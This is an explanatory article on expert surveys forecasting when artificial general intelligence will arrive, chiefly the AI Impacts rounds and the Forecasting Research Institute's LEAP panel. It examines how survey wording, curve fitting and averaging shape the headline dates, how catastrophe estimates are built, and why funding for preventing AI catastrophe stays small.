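# Expert estimates of when AGI will arrive, and why catastrophic AI risk receives little funding

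## The forecasts, the risk and the money

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most cognitive work. Researchers have surveyed specialists about when it will arrive since at least 2009, and many respondents have given it an even chance of arriving within a few decades. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run four such surveys of people who publish at leading AI venues. It conducted the latest in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Respondents gave even odds that machines would outdo people at every task by 2042, as the Hungarian business site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

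*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that most respondents in the 2023 round also gave advanced AI at least a 5% chance of causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and that 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. Yet public spending on preventing such a catastrophe is small compared with spending on AI itself. A common explanation is that people and their governments think the catastrophe is too unlikely to be worth paying to prevent. Whether that is right depends on several quantities that are easily confused, the first of which is the date when AGI will arrive.

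### Why two dates for AGI may concern different events

AI Impacts asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It tells respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider whether the machines are feasible, not whether anyone will adopt them.

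The Forecasting Research Institute uses another threshold in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, the public and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and most have no special knowledge of AI. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the "90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, and it may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

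A system that drafted contracts and ran laboratories' data analysis better than 90% of professionals, at triple their wages, could meet the LEAP definition but fall short of HLMI on two counts, its cost and its inability to wire a house. The wiring requirement affects the HLMI date, because the preprint of the 2023 survey (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) lists wiring a new home among the slower milestones, with a 50% chance of being feasible only after 17 years. The LEAP definition is stricter in other ways. The system must be on sale, while HLMI need only be feasible, and panelists forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists.

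Surveys that use the term HLMI don't all define it the same way. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom defined it as AI that can handle "most human professions" at least as well as an ordinary person, and conceded afterwards that they might have done better to specify "most". AI Impacts deliberately adopted a stricter definition, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report of its first survey, describes as more demanding. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang and colleagues gave one of their two samples an intermediate definition, "human-level machine intelligence", which covers more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, measured against the median person paid to do each task in 2019. Specialists mix these definitions up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report by Sarma, Bhatt and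 colleagues for the research organization RAND, at one point attaches Müller and Bostrom's easier definition to a result that AI Impacts obtained with its harder one. Small changes of wording can matter a great deal. When AI Impacts asks when machines could do every *occupation*, researchers give dates decades later than when it asks about every *task*.

AGI has already arrived if it is defined loosely enough. Cybernews, an online publication, polled 103 AI researchers in 2026, and 22.3% said AGI already exists, as Playtech reported in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Cybernews had described AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. The poll is too small to represent the field, and its respondents mean a different event from those who say AGI will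 arrive in 2042.

Forecasters also differ over which stage of a technology they mean. Sarma and colleagues separate when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it starts to measurably change productivity, jobs or security. Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the last, so predictions of AGI by 2030 and of no large effect on employment before 2045 can both come true.

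### What "50% by 2045" means

A careful forecaster gives a probability distribution over many years rather than a single date. Forecasters usually write this as a running total, F(t), the probability that AGI exists by year t. The total starts near zero, never falls, and may level off below 100% if the forecaster thinks AGI might never arrive. The median is the year m at which F(m) = 50%, so AGI is as likely to arrive by then as not. It need not be the most probable single year.

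A forecast of "50% by 2045" also implies some chance that AGI will arrive years earlier. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of arrival is the same in every year after 2026, if AGI has not already arrived, and that the total reaches 50% at the end of 2045. The yearly chance is then about 3.6%, and the total is about 14% by the end of 2030 and 28% by the end of 2035. A government that treated the median as a deadline and planned to begin work in 2040 would be accepting a large chance of being late.

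Forecasts with the same median can have different shapes. Another forecaster might arrive at the same median by putting nearly all her probability between 2040 and 2050. Surveys therefore ask for several points on the curve. The combined forecast from the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, places the 25% point in the early 2030s. As a group, the respondents thus put about as much probability on the first decade after the survey as on the next fifteen years.

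Some median forecasts are conditional. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median LEAP expert gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median expert put the chance of arrival before 2100 at 80%, so the overall chances are roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These products are approximate because the figures are medians of separate answers, but they place the overall even-odds year between 2050 and 2065. The median expert is the person in the middle when all the answers are put in order, while a median year is the year by which one person gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived.

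### From arrival to catastrophe

Arrival is not harm. The probability of a catastrophe through AGI is a product:

P(AGI arrives by a given year) × P(catastrophe, given that arrival)

Suppose the invented forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2045 also thinks that, if it does, it has a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe. Her probability of a catastrophe from AGI that arrives by 2045 is then 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. Someone who expects AGI sooner but trusts its makers more could reach the same 5% by putting the chance of arrival by 2045 at 90% and the chance that it then leads to catastrophe at about 5.6%.

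Survey questions do not always separate the factors. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, which isolates the second factor. The median answer for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean was 9%. They also asked some respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similar disempowerment, without assuming HLMI. Answers to this question already allow for the chance that the technology never arrives, so multiplying them by an arrival probability would discount the risk twice. The median was again 5%, but the mean was 16.2%, when one would expect it to be lower than the 9% for the question that assumes HLMI. This question also covers harm from AI short of HLMI, and its wording about disempowerment is broader, which could explain part of the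 gap. But the pattern also suggests that few respondents multiplied the probability of arrival by the probability of harm.

The factors are also not independent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Panelists reasoned that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. An early date for AGI may therefore raise both factors, and a harm estimate that assumes a distant date does not apply to a near one.

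These figures depend on what counts as a catastrophe. Catastrophic risk generally means the chance of harm on the scale of millions of deaths or worse, but each study sets its own threshold. For LEAP, more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period must die by its end, which is about 800 million people at today's population. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study by MIT researchers in which 272 experts rated risks anonymously over several rounds, uses a far lower threshold. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), it counts more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy as catastrophic. LEAP treats $100 billion in damage as a "smaller-scale" event. The MIT study's experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely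 to reach its threshold by 2030, while the LEAP experts' median for the same year was between 0.08% and 1%, depending on the pace of progress. The MIT panel drew on people who work on AI harms, some of whom had nominated themselves, which may have raised its estimates, but the difference in thresholds alone would account for a wide gap.

AI could cause a catastrophe before AGI arrives. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, describes three ways AI might cause a global catastrophe, and only one of them, loss of control over a superhuman system, requires AGI. People could also use less capable systems to wage more destructive war or escalate a conflict by accident, and AI could advance fields such as bioscience faster than people learn to govern them. Sarma and colleagues likewise expect that dangerous abilities in hacking, biology or persuasion may come before AGI,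 however it is defined. The product above is therefore a minimum, and the forecaster with her 5% still has to add the chance she gives to disasters from less capable systems.

### Estimated and perceived likelihood

The expert estimates above are judgments about something that has never happened, so there is no observed frequency to base them on. The explanation for small budgets depends instead on the perceived likelihood, which is how likely the public or an official believes the event to be.

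Laypeople's estimates of AI risk can be lower or higher than experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the opposite pattern among the audience at a public event at Harvard. Before the event began, the audience's median for extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% band, while the AI Impacts median for researchers was 5% in 2023 and had risen to 10% by the end of 2024. However, people who choose to attend such an event are hardly typical of the public.

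People's worry about AI is a poor measure of how likely or how severe they think the harm would be. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved, and pointed out that a high rating might mean that a scenario is likely, that it would be especially disastrous, or both. A poll in which most people say they are worried about AI therefore doesn't measure how likely they think harm is.

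### What counts as spending on the risk

Money for building or adopting AI does not count as safety funding, even where better systems turn out to be safer. AI Impacts defines safety research as AI-related work whose primary aim is to minimize the risks of AI systems, beyond what improvements in capability achieve anyway. Safety funding also includes money for government testing, such as the evaluations of advanced models' capabilities by Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

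It is harder to decide what counts as spending on preparedness, meaning money spent before a disaster to prevent it or limit its harm. Noy and Uher (2022) give an example from outside AI in *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, a survey of catastrophic risks that they think economists neglect. A global system for monitoring volcanoes would cost an estimated $370 million a year, and its expected benefit would be at least ten times as much. For AI, the equivalent might be plans for responding to a large cyberattack on power grids, or a vaccine program that would also blunt a pathogen designed with AI's help. Few budgets would list the vaccines under AI, so any total for spending on "AI risk" leaves out some of the money that reduces it.

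### The explanation and its rivals

The explanation to be tested makes two claims. The first is that the people who set budgets, or the voters they answer to, think an AI catastrophe is unlikely. The second is that budgets are small for this reason, and would grow if those people thought a catastrophe was more likely.

The second claim is harder to establish. Sarma and colleagues note that defense planners prepare for contingencies without first agreeing on how probable they are. The same report argues that a crisis over Taiwan or an attack like that of September 11, 2001 calls for comprehensive planning even if officials think it unlikely. If governments pay to prepare for some dangers they consider improbable, low probability cannot fully explain why they neglect another.

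Three rival explanations don't require a low estimate of the risk, so a minister could sincerely put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and still approve a small budget. First, political incentives may discourage prevention. The American judge Richard Posner points out in his account of neglected catastrophes that an official who pays for prevention today may have left office before anyone notices the benefit. Second, each country has a reason to wait for others to act, because a country that pays for safety bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with every other country. Third, officials may doubt that money would help. If they see a forecast that an event has a 20% chance, to use Sarma and colleagues' example, they still know little about whether any particular action would change that chance.

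## How survey answers become a date for AGI

Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey did not see the calculation that produced its 2047 date. Each person gave three numbers, and the researchers fitted a curve to them. The average of some 1,700 of these curves crosses 50% in 2047. Changing the wording of the question or the method of combining the answers can move the date by decades.

### Who is invited and what they are asked

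For the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 of these people, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. Of the people they reached, 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. In 2024 AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, or 10%, according to Portfolio.hu. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 for the analysis.

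To keep the questionnaire short, the researchers gave most questions to a random subset of respondents. In 2023 they used 1,714 sets of answers about HLMI, the point at which machines could outdo people at every task. They told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so anyone who expected a war to halt research in the 2030s had to set that expectation aside.

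A random half of the respondents received the question in a "fixed-probabilities" form. They wrote down how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half received a "fixed-years" form and wrote down the chance that HLMI would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. (For other milestones the last interval is 50 years. The 40 crept into an earlier round by mistake, and the researchers kept it so that rounds would be comparable.)

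The researchers discard any set of answers in which the probability falls as time passes, which is impossible. They read "2033" as ten years when the form asks for a number of years, and they enter "never" as 100 million years.

### From three answers to a curve

Three points don't give a probability for every year, so Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's answers. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves often used for waiting times, which has two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ. The probability that the event has happened within t years is

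G(t) = [1 / (Γ(k) θ^k)] ∫₀ᵗ x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) dx

where the term in square brackets makes the curve level off at exactly 100%. If a respondent gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for times t₁, t₂ and t₃, a computer searches for the k and θ that minimize

(p₁ − G(t₁))² + (p₂ − G(t₂))² + (p₃ − G(t₃))²

A respondent might give HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports these as the median answers in the fixed-probabilities half of the 2023 survey. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of about 17 years closely fits these answers, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at the same points.

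Other people's answers fit badly, because a curve with only two adjustable numbers generally can't pass through three points. Adamczewski found one respondent who gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but whose fitted curve implied 99.98%. He informally estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor. He refitted the data with more flexible curves that pass through all three points, and with several other standard families of curves. The combined forecast barely changed, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable, so the choice of curve is not a serious source of error in the published date.

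### Averaging the curves

The combined forecast for each year is the ordinary mean of the individual curves. If the n respondents have curves F₁, F₂ and so on up to Fₙ, it is

F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and the published date is the year in which F̄(t) reaches 50%. Three invented respondents show what the averaging does.

| | Chance of HLMI by 2030 | Chance of HLMI by 2045 |
|---|---|---|
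| First respondent | 50% | 90% |
| Second respondent | 10% | 50% |
| Third respondent | 0% | 1% |
| Mean | 20% | 47% |
| Median | 10% | 50% |

The mean for 2030 is 20%, although two of the three respondents gave 10% or less. Without the first respondent it would be 5%. Probabilities can't fall below zero, so when most people think an event very unlikely, their low answers can't offset one high answer. By 2045 the third respondent has the larger effect and pulls the mean below the median, so the median reaches 50% in 2045 and the mean reaches it a little later. Averaging thus tends to raise the early part of the curve and lower the late part, but it may hardly change the year when the curve reaches 50%.

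The real answers have the same skew. In 2023, AI Impacts asked the fixed-years group for the chance of HLMI within ten years. The mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%, by Adamczewski's count. About one respondent in seven gave 50% or more. A confident minority most affects the part of the curve that produces headline figures such as "10% by 2027".

Although the mean isn't the view of a typical respondent, it is still reasonable to use when you don't know whom to trust. It is the probability you would hold if you picked one respondent at random and adopted her forecast.

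The obvious alternatives also have problems. If we average the years instead of the probabilities, the people who answered "never" dominate the result. The mean time to a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50 years. Another method converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. This gives more weight to forecasts near 0% or 100%. For two forecasts of 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the odds method gives 3.2%. If the lower forecast drops to 0.1%, the mean falls only to 5.05%, but the odds method falls to 1.0%.

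Adamczewski could not apply the odds method directly, because in almost every year some respondents' curves are at 0% or 100%, and a single zero makes the product zero. He could apply it after capping the extreme answers, and caps of about 10% and 90% gave roughly the same result as the ordinary mean. A forecast of 1% therefore counts much the same as one of 10% in the published average. He considers this too strong a correction for overconfidence, since the questionnaire asks people for their 10% and 90% points.

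### Asking for years or for probabilities

The form of the question changes the respondents' forecast as a group, though someone with a settled view of when HLMI will arrive would produce the same curve either way. In 2023 the fixed-probabilities half gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, by 2040, while the fixed-years half gave it the same chance within 34 years, by 2057. Respondents were assigned to the halves at random, so the difference must come from the question. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate and give the two equal weight, which is how they arrive at 2047.

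The fixed-years form also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 rounds, and it does the same for nearer, more familiar events. Half of the fixed-years group thought there was at most a 50% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043. Only about 15% of the fixed-probabilities group gave 2043 or later as the year when the chance would reach 50%. This suggests that many people work out a forecast only when asked, and that the numbers in the question influence it. Adamczewski allows that "unstable" might describe expert opinion on the date more accurately than "divided".

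Wording can have far larger effects on estimates of rare events. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study of existential risk by Karger and colleagues, which asked college graduates to estimate the risk from AI in two ways. The answers differed by a factor of nearly a million, with much lower estimates when the question gave examples of the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers may be less affected by wording because they are used to working with numbers, but they are unlikely to be immune.

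### Every task or every occupation

Wording changes the date most when AI Impacts asks about jobs. In 2023, a separate group of 774 respondents forecast the date of full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts again told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of FAOL by 2116, 69 years after the date for HLMI. In the 2024 round, Portfolio.hu reports, the dates were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, still 56 years apart.

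It is strange that the forecasts put FAOL after HLMI at all, let alone decades after. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. Averaging didn't create the gap, which also appears in the raw answers. In the fixed-probabilities half, the median answer for when there would be a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL.

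Grace and colleagues list several possible reasons for the difference and endorse none. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, so the FAOL group may have allowed for wars or economic collapse. By 2051 the averaged FAOL curve stands at about 20% and the HLMI curve slightly above 50%. For disruption alone to account for the difference, respondents would have to think it at least 60% likely that some disaster will prevent full automation by then.

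The FAOL group also first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking through hard cases may have made them more cautious. If so, the HLMI date may be too early because its respondents didn't do this exercise, or the FAOL date may be too late because the exercise focused respondents on the jobs that are hardest to automate. The order of the questions isn't enough to tell which.

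Another possible explanation is that people picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". The answers about particular jobs suggest this isn't the full explanation. Respondents expected AI researchers to be harder to automate than surgeons, although AI research involves little manual skill. When asked to name a job likely to be among the last automated, they most often chose one in computing or mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and health care (56).

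The last suggestion is that people ignored the instruction about feasibility and forecast when employers would actually replace their workers. Adoption usually lags invention, so this would at least push the date in the right direction. But the researchers base the idea on their experience of testing the questions, and it doesn't explain why people would ignore the instruction for occupations but follow it for tasks.

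The contrast between tasks and occupations can't explain another, smaller inconsistency. Respondents expected machines to outdo people at *every* task after 24 years, but to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, after 27. Different people answered the two questions and the gap is only three years, but it is weak evidence that some respondents don't take "every task" literally. They may imagine a generally capable machine and overlook the hardest things that people do.

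In a third approach, Grace and colleagues asked people how far their own area of AI had come toward human-level performance since they started working in it, then projected that pace forward in a straight line. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This is mild support for the HLMI date at best, because an area such as speech recognition can reach human level long before machines can do everything else, and people who think human-level performance is far off may also misjudge how far their field has come.

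### What the reanalysis changes

AI Impacts published Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data in December 2024. He treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pools the answers with equal weight. He also replaces the mean with the median and uses the flexible curves. The table sets his preferred forecast beside the original method, which he reran. (His rerun puts even odds of FAOL in 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

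| Question | Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, pooled | Flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Pooling the questions accounts for nearly all of the move from 2047 to 2073. When Adamczewski applies his method to each question separately, the middle years are very similar to the published ones. Switching to the median mainly moves the ends of the curve toward the middle, so his pooled forecast reaches 80% before either of the original forecasts.

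Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement and very low confidence in his choice of the median, which he made because it gives the same result whether it is applied to years or to probabilities. It would therefore be wrong to read 2073 as a correction of 2047. He argues for pooling on the practical grounds that people remember a single number and that writers will pick one if researchers publish two. Of the 20 articles he looked at that cited the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

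The objection to pooling is that respondents evidently understood the questions differently, so the pooled date may not describe any event they had in mind. This objection also applies to some extent to the published date of 2047, which already combines the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers.

His other recommendation, to show how much respondents disagree, is easier to accept. The charts in the original papers show a narrow band around the mean, which measures how precisely the survey has estimated that mean. With so many respondents, the band would be narrow even if they disagreed completely. Adamczewski instead shows the range that contains the middle half of the forecasts. For automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048, a quarter of respondents gave less than 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%. For FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, many gave probabilities close to zero and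 many others close to 100%, so an average near the middle matches few people's views.

### Forecasting what a panel will say

ESPAI has a further weakness, which is that its forecasts are hard to score. HLMI could arrive, by the survey's definition, without anyone building it. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel asks instead when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which a vote can settle. An earlier forecasting tournament, the XPT, relied on one judge. Its superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

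A LEAP answer therefore combines a forecast about technology with a forecast about opinion. A panelist who expects a system to meet the definition in 2040, but expects her fellow panelists to argue until 2045 about whether it does, would answer 2045.

Forecasts of opinion are also easy to misreport. In another LEAP question, respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and estimate what percentage of panelists will then choose each scenario as the best match for what happened. The average expert estimated 23% for the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, in which AI would write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develop new cures for cancer on its own. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) criticized the question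 in November 2025, and Bouchard soon added that the report had presented expected shares of the panel as probabilities.

The two can differ widely. Suppose a panelist is sure that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed, and that about a quarter of her colleagues will call it rapid progress. She answers 25%, yet she thinks there is almost no chance that most of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. Another panelist also answers 25%, but because she thinks there is a 25% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. We can't convert the average of such answers into a probability without knowing which kind of panelist gave them.

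The institute accepted the point and changed its report. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute's announcement of the panel, the report now says the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction doesn't affect LEAP's AGI date, because on that question panelists do give a probability that a majority will agree.

Some critics also complained that even the slowest scenario in the question assumes a good deal of progress, and this complaint remains unresolved. In the discussion under titotal's post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, one commenter argued that starting from such an ambitious scenario makes the answers hard to interpret. A panelist who expected less progress could still choose "slow" as the best match, but the choice of scenarios may have shifted her idea of what was normal. The institute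 can't tell how much this mattered unless it words the question differently for some panelists, as AI Impacts does for a random half of its respondents.

### Who doesn't answer

The people who reply to a survey may differ from those who ignore it, even when the response rate is normal. Katja Grace, who has led all four ESPAI rounds, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025 that misunderstandings have made the survey's method look less robust than it is. A low response rate is normal for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26% and would predict about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people.

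The researchers tried to attract people with no special interest in the subject. They offered $50, or an equivalent gift to charity, for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. A pilot had shown that payment substantially increased the response. Their invitations described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", but also linked to earlier rounds, where recipients could have learned more.

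They then used public information to compare random samples of 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among those who replied, and women 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited, and people in Asia 84% as likely. These gaps affect the combined date only if the groups' forecasts differ. Forecasts of HLMI did not vary significantly with citations, but respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. More replies from Asia would therefore probably have made the combined date a little earlier.

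A comparison of this kind can't detect differences of opinion between people with the same recorded characteristics, so the researchers also asked respondents how much they had already thought about the subject. Only 7.6% had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and 10.3% about the social impact of machines smarter than people. Grace and colleagues take this as evidence that committed believers did not dominate the sample. That evidence is weaker if one also counts those who had thought "a lot" about the social impact, since the two groups together come to 1,113 people, or about two-fifths of all respondents. They were about twice as likely as people who had thought little about it to give an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance (71% against 34%). If they were also more likely to reply to the survey, it overstates how much danger the field as a whole sees.

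Studying the people invited to a survey can't show what those who weren't invited think. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their own field, which would make the dates too early. A gap in ESPAI's sample probably has the opposite effect. ESPAI draws its names from venues where the leading AI companies publish less and less, and its authors think researchers at those companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 round, as Portfolio.hu reports. The heads of those companies expect much faster progress than the median LEAP expert does. If their researchers agree, including more of them would make ESPAI's date earlier. That date wouldn't necessarily be more accurate, because people who work on the most advanced systems know more about them but also have more reason to believe in them.

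## What experts now estimate

In the 2024 round of ESPAI, the newest large survey of AI researchers, the 1,580 people whose answers AI Impacts analyzed gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042. That is the earliest date in the survey's series, five years earlier than the 2023 estimate. AI Impacts' report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". AI Impacts calls the 2024 survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, although 2,778 people had answered its own 2023 round.

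Respondents answered before companies released any of the models of 2025 and 2026, so the same people might well give a different date today.

### How the date has moved

The table sets the 2042 date beside those from five earlier surveys.

| Survey taken in | Respondents | Event | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 conference attendees and leading AI researchers | Machines can do most human professions | 2040–2050 |
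| 2016 | 352 authors at AI venues | HLMI | 2061 |
| 2019 | About 300 authors at AI venues | Machines can do over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 authors at AI venues | HLMI | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 authors at AI venues | HLMI | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 authors at AI venues | HLMI | 2042 |

Müller and Bostrom ran the 2012–13 survey, and Zhang and colleagues ran the 2019 one. The other four are ESPAI rounds, and their dates come from Portfolio.hu's report on the 2024 results. Recalculating old answers can shift a date slightly. AI Impacts had earlier given 2060 for the 2022 round, a year later than the date in the table.

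The 2012–13 respondents were forecasting an easier event, so the apparent shift in the last column to later dates and then back to earlier ones is misleading. They were also more confident that the event would happen eventually. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports their median forecast as a 90% chance by 2075.

The four ESPAI rounds are easier to compare because AI Impacts kept the definition of HLMI the same. The date by which researchers gave HLMI even odds moved only two years earlier between the 2016 and 2022 rounds, then 12 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and another five between 2023 and 2024. That date was 45 years away in the 2016 survey and 18 years away in the 2024 survey. Eight years of the 27-year difference are the time that passed between the two surveys, and the other 19 reflect a change in the forecast or in who answered.

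The date for full automation of labor has moved even further, coming 66 years closer in two rounds. The combined forecast gave it a 50% chance by 2164 in the 2022 round, by 2116 in 2023 and by 2098 in 2024. Quoting 2042 alone leaves out this later date from the same survey. Adamczewski advises against reducing the results to a single median year at all. He would give two points on the curve, such as the years by which the chance reaches 20% and 80%, to show how wide the forecast is.

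### The LEAP panel's later date

LEAP's experts expect AGI later than ESPAI's respondents expect HLMI, although they answered more than a year afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them about AGI between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, a median arrival year of 2050. Multiplying the experts' conditional forecasts by that 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. On a straight line between the last two, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, but with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047, which implies an overall chance of roughly 40% by that year.

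Multiplying the median answers to the two questions is a shortcut that can be far off when those medians come from different people, as an example with three invented panelists shows.

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First panelist | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| Second panelist | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Third panelist | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 25% |

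Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median of the panelists' own overall forecasts is 25%. Much of the gap comes from the first panelist, who is nearly sure that AGI will arrive but expects it late. If the people most confident of AGI also expected it soonest, the same panelist would be in the middle on both questions, and multiplying the medians would give the right answer. Real panelists probably follow roughly that pattern, so the true overall figures may be close to 20%, 40% and 60%. The institute could find the true figures by multiplying each panelist's two answers before taking the median.

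LEAP's experts think AI will probably have a major impact before AGI arrives. In the same wave, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, forecaster Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their impact. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be at level 8, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. Together, these give a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity by 2040, while the chance that the panel will agree by 2039 that AGI exists is only about 20%. The two figures are compatible if AI can transform an economy without beating the best tenth of professionals in every occupation.

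Opinion had moved gradually toward larger effects since the institute asked the same question nine months earlier. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast.

The same wave included near-term forecasts of how models will score on a measure from METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. METR estimates the longest software task, in hours of human expert work, that a model can complete 80% of the time. The best model's score was about 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert gave even odds that a model would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave even odds by 2028. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the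 survey was still open, METR published a score of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, nearly matching that forecast more than seven months early.

LEAP's experts also disagree a good deal, which the medians don't show. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 LEAP question about whether AI will solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less.

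### People who expect AGI sooner

People who work on AI risk tend to give much earlier dates. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety answered a survey before a conference on existential security, the effort to protect humanity from extinction and similar disasters. Their median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, nine years before ESPAI's date for HLMI and more than twenty years before LEAP's overall even-odds year. These respondents follow AI closely, but many chose their careers because they expected powerful AI soon, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same answer from 59 researchers picked at random.

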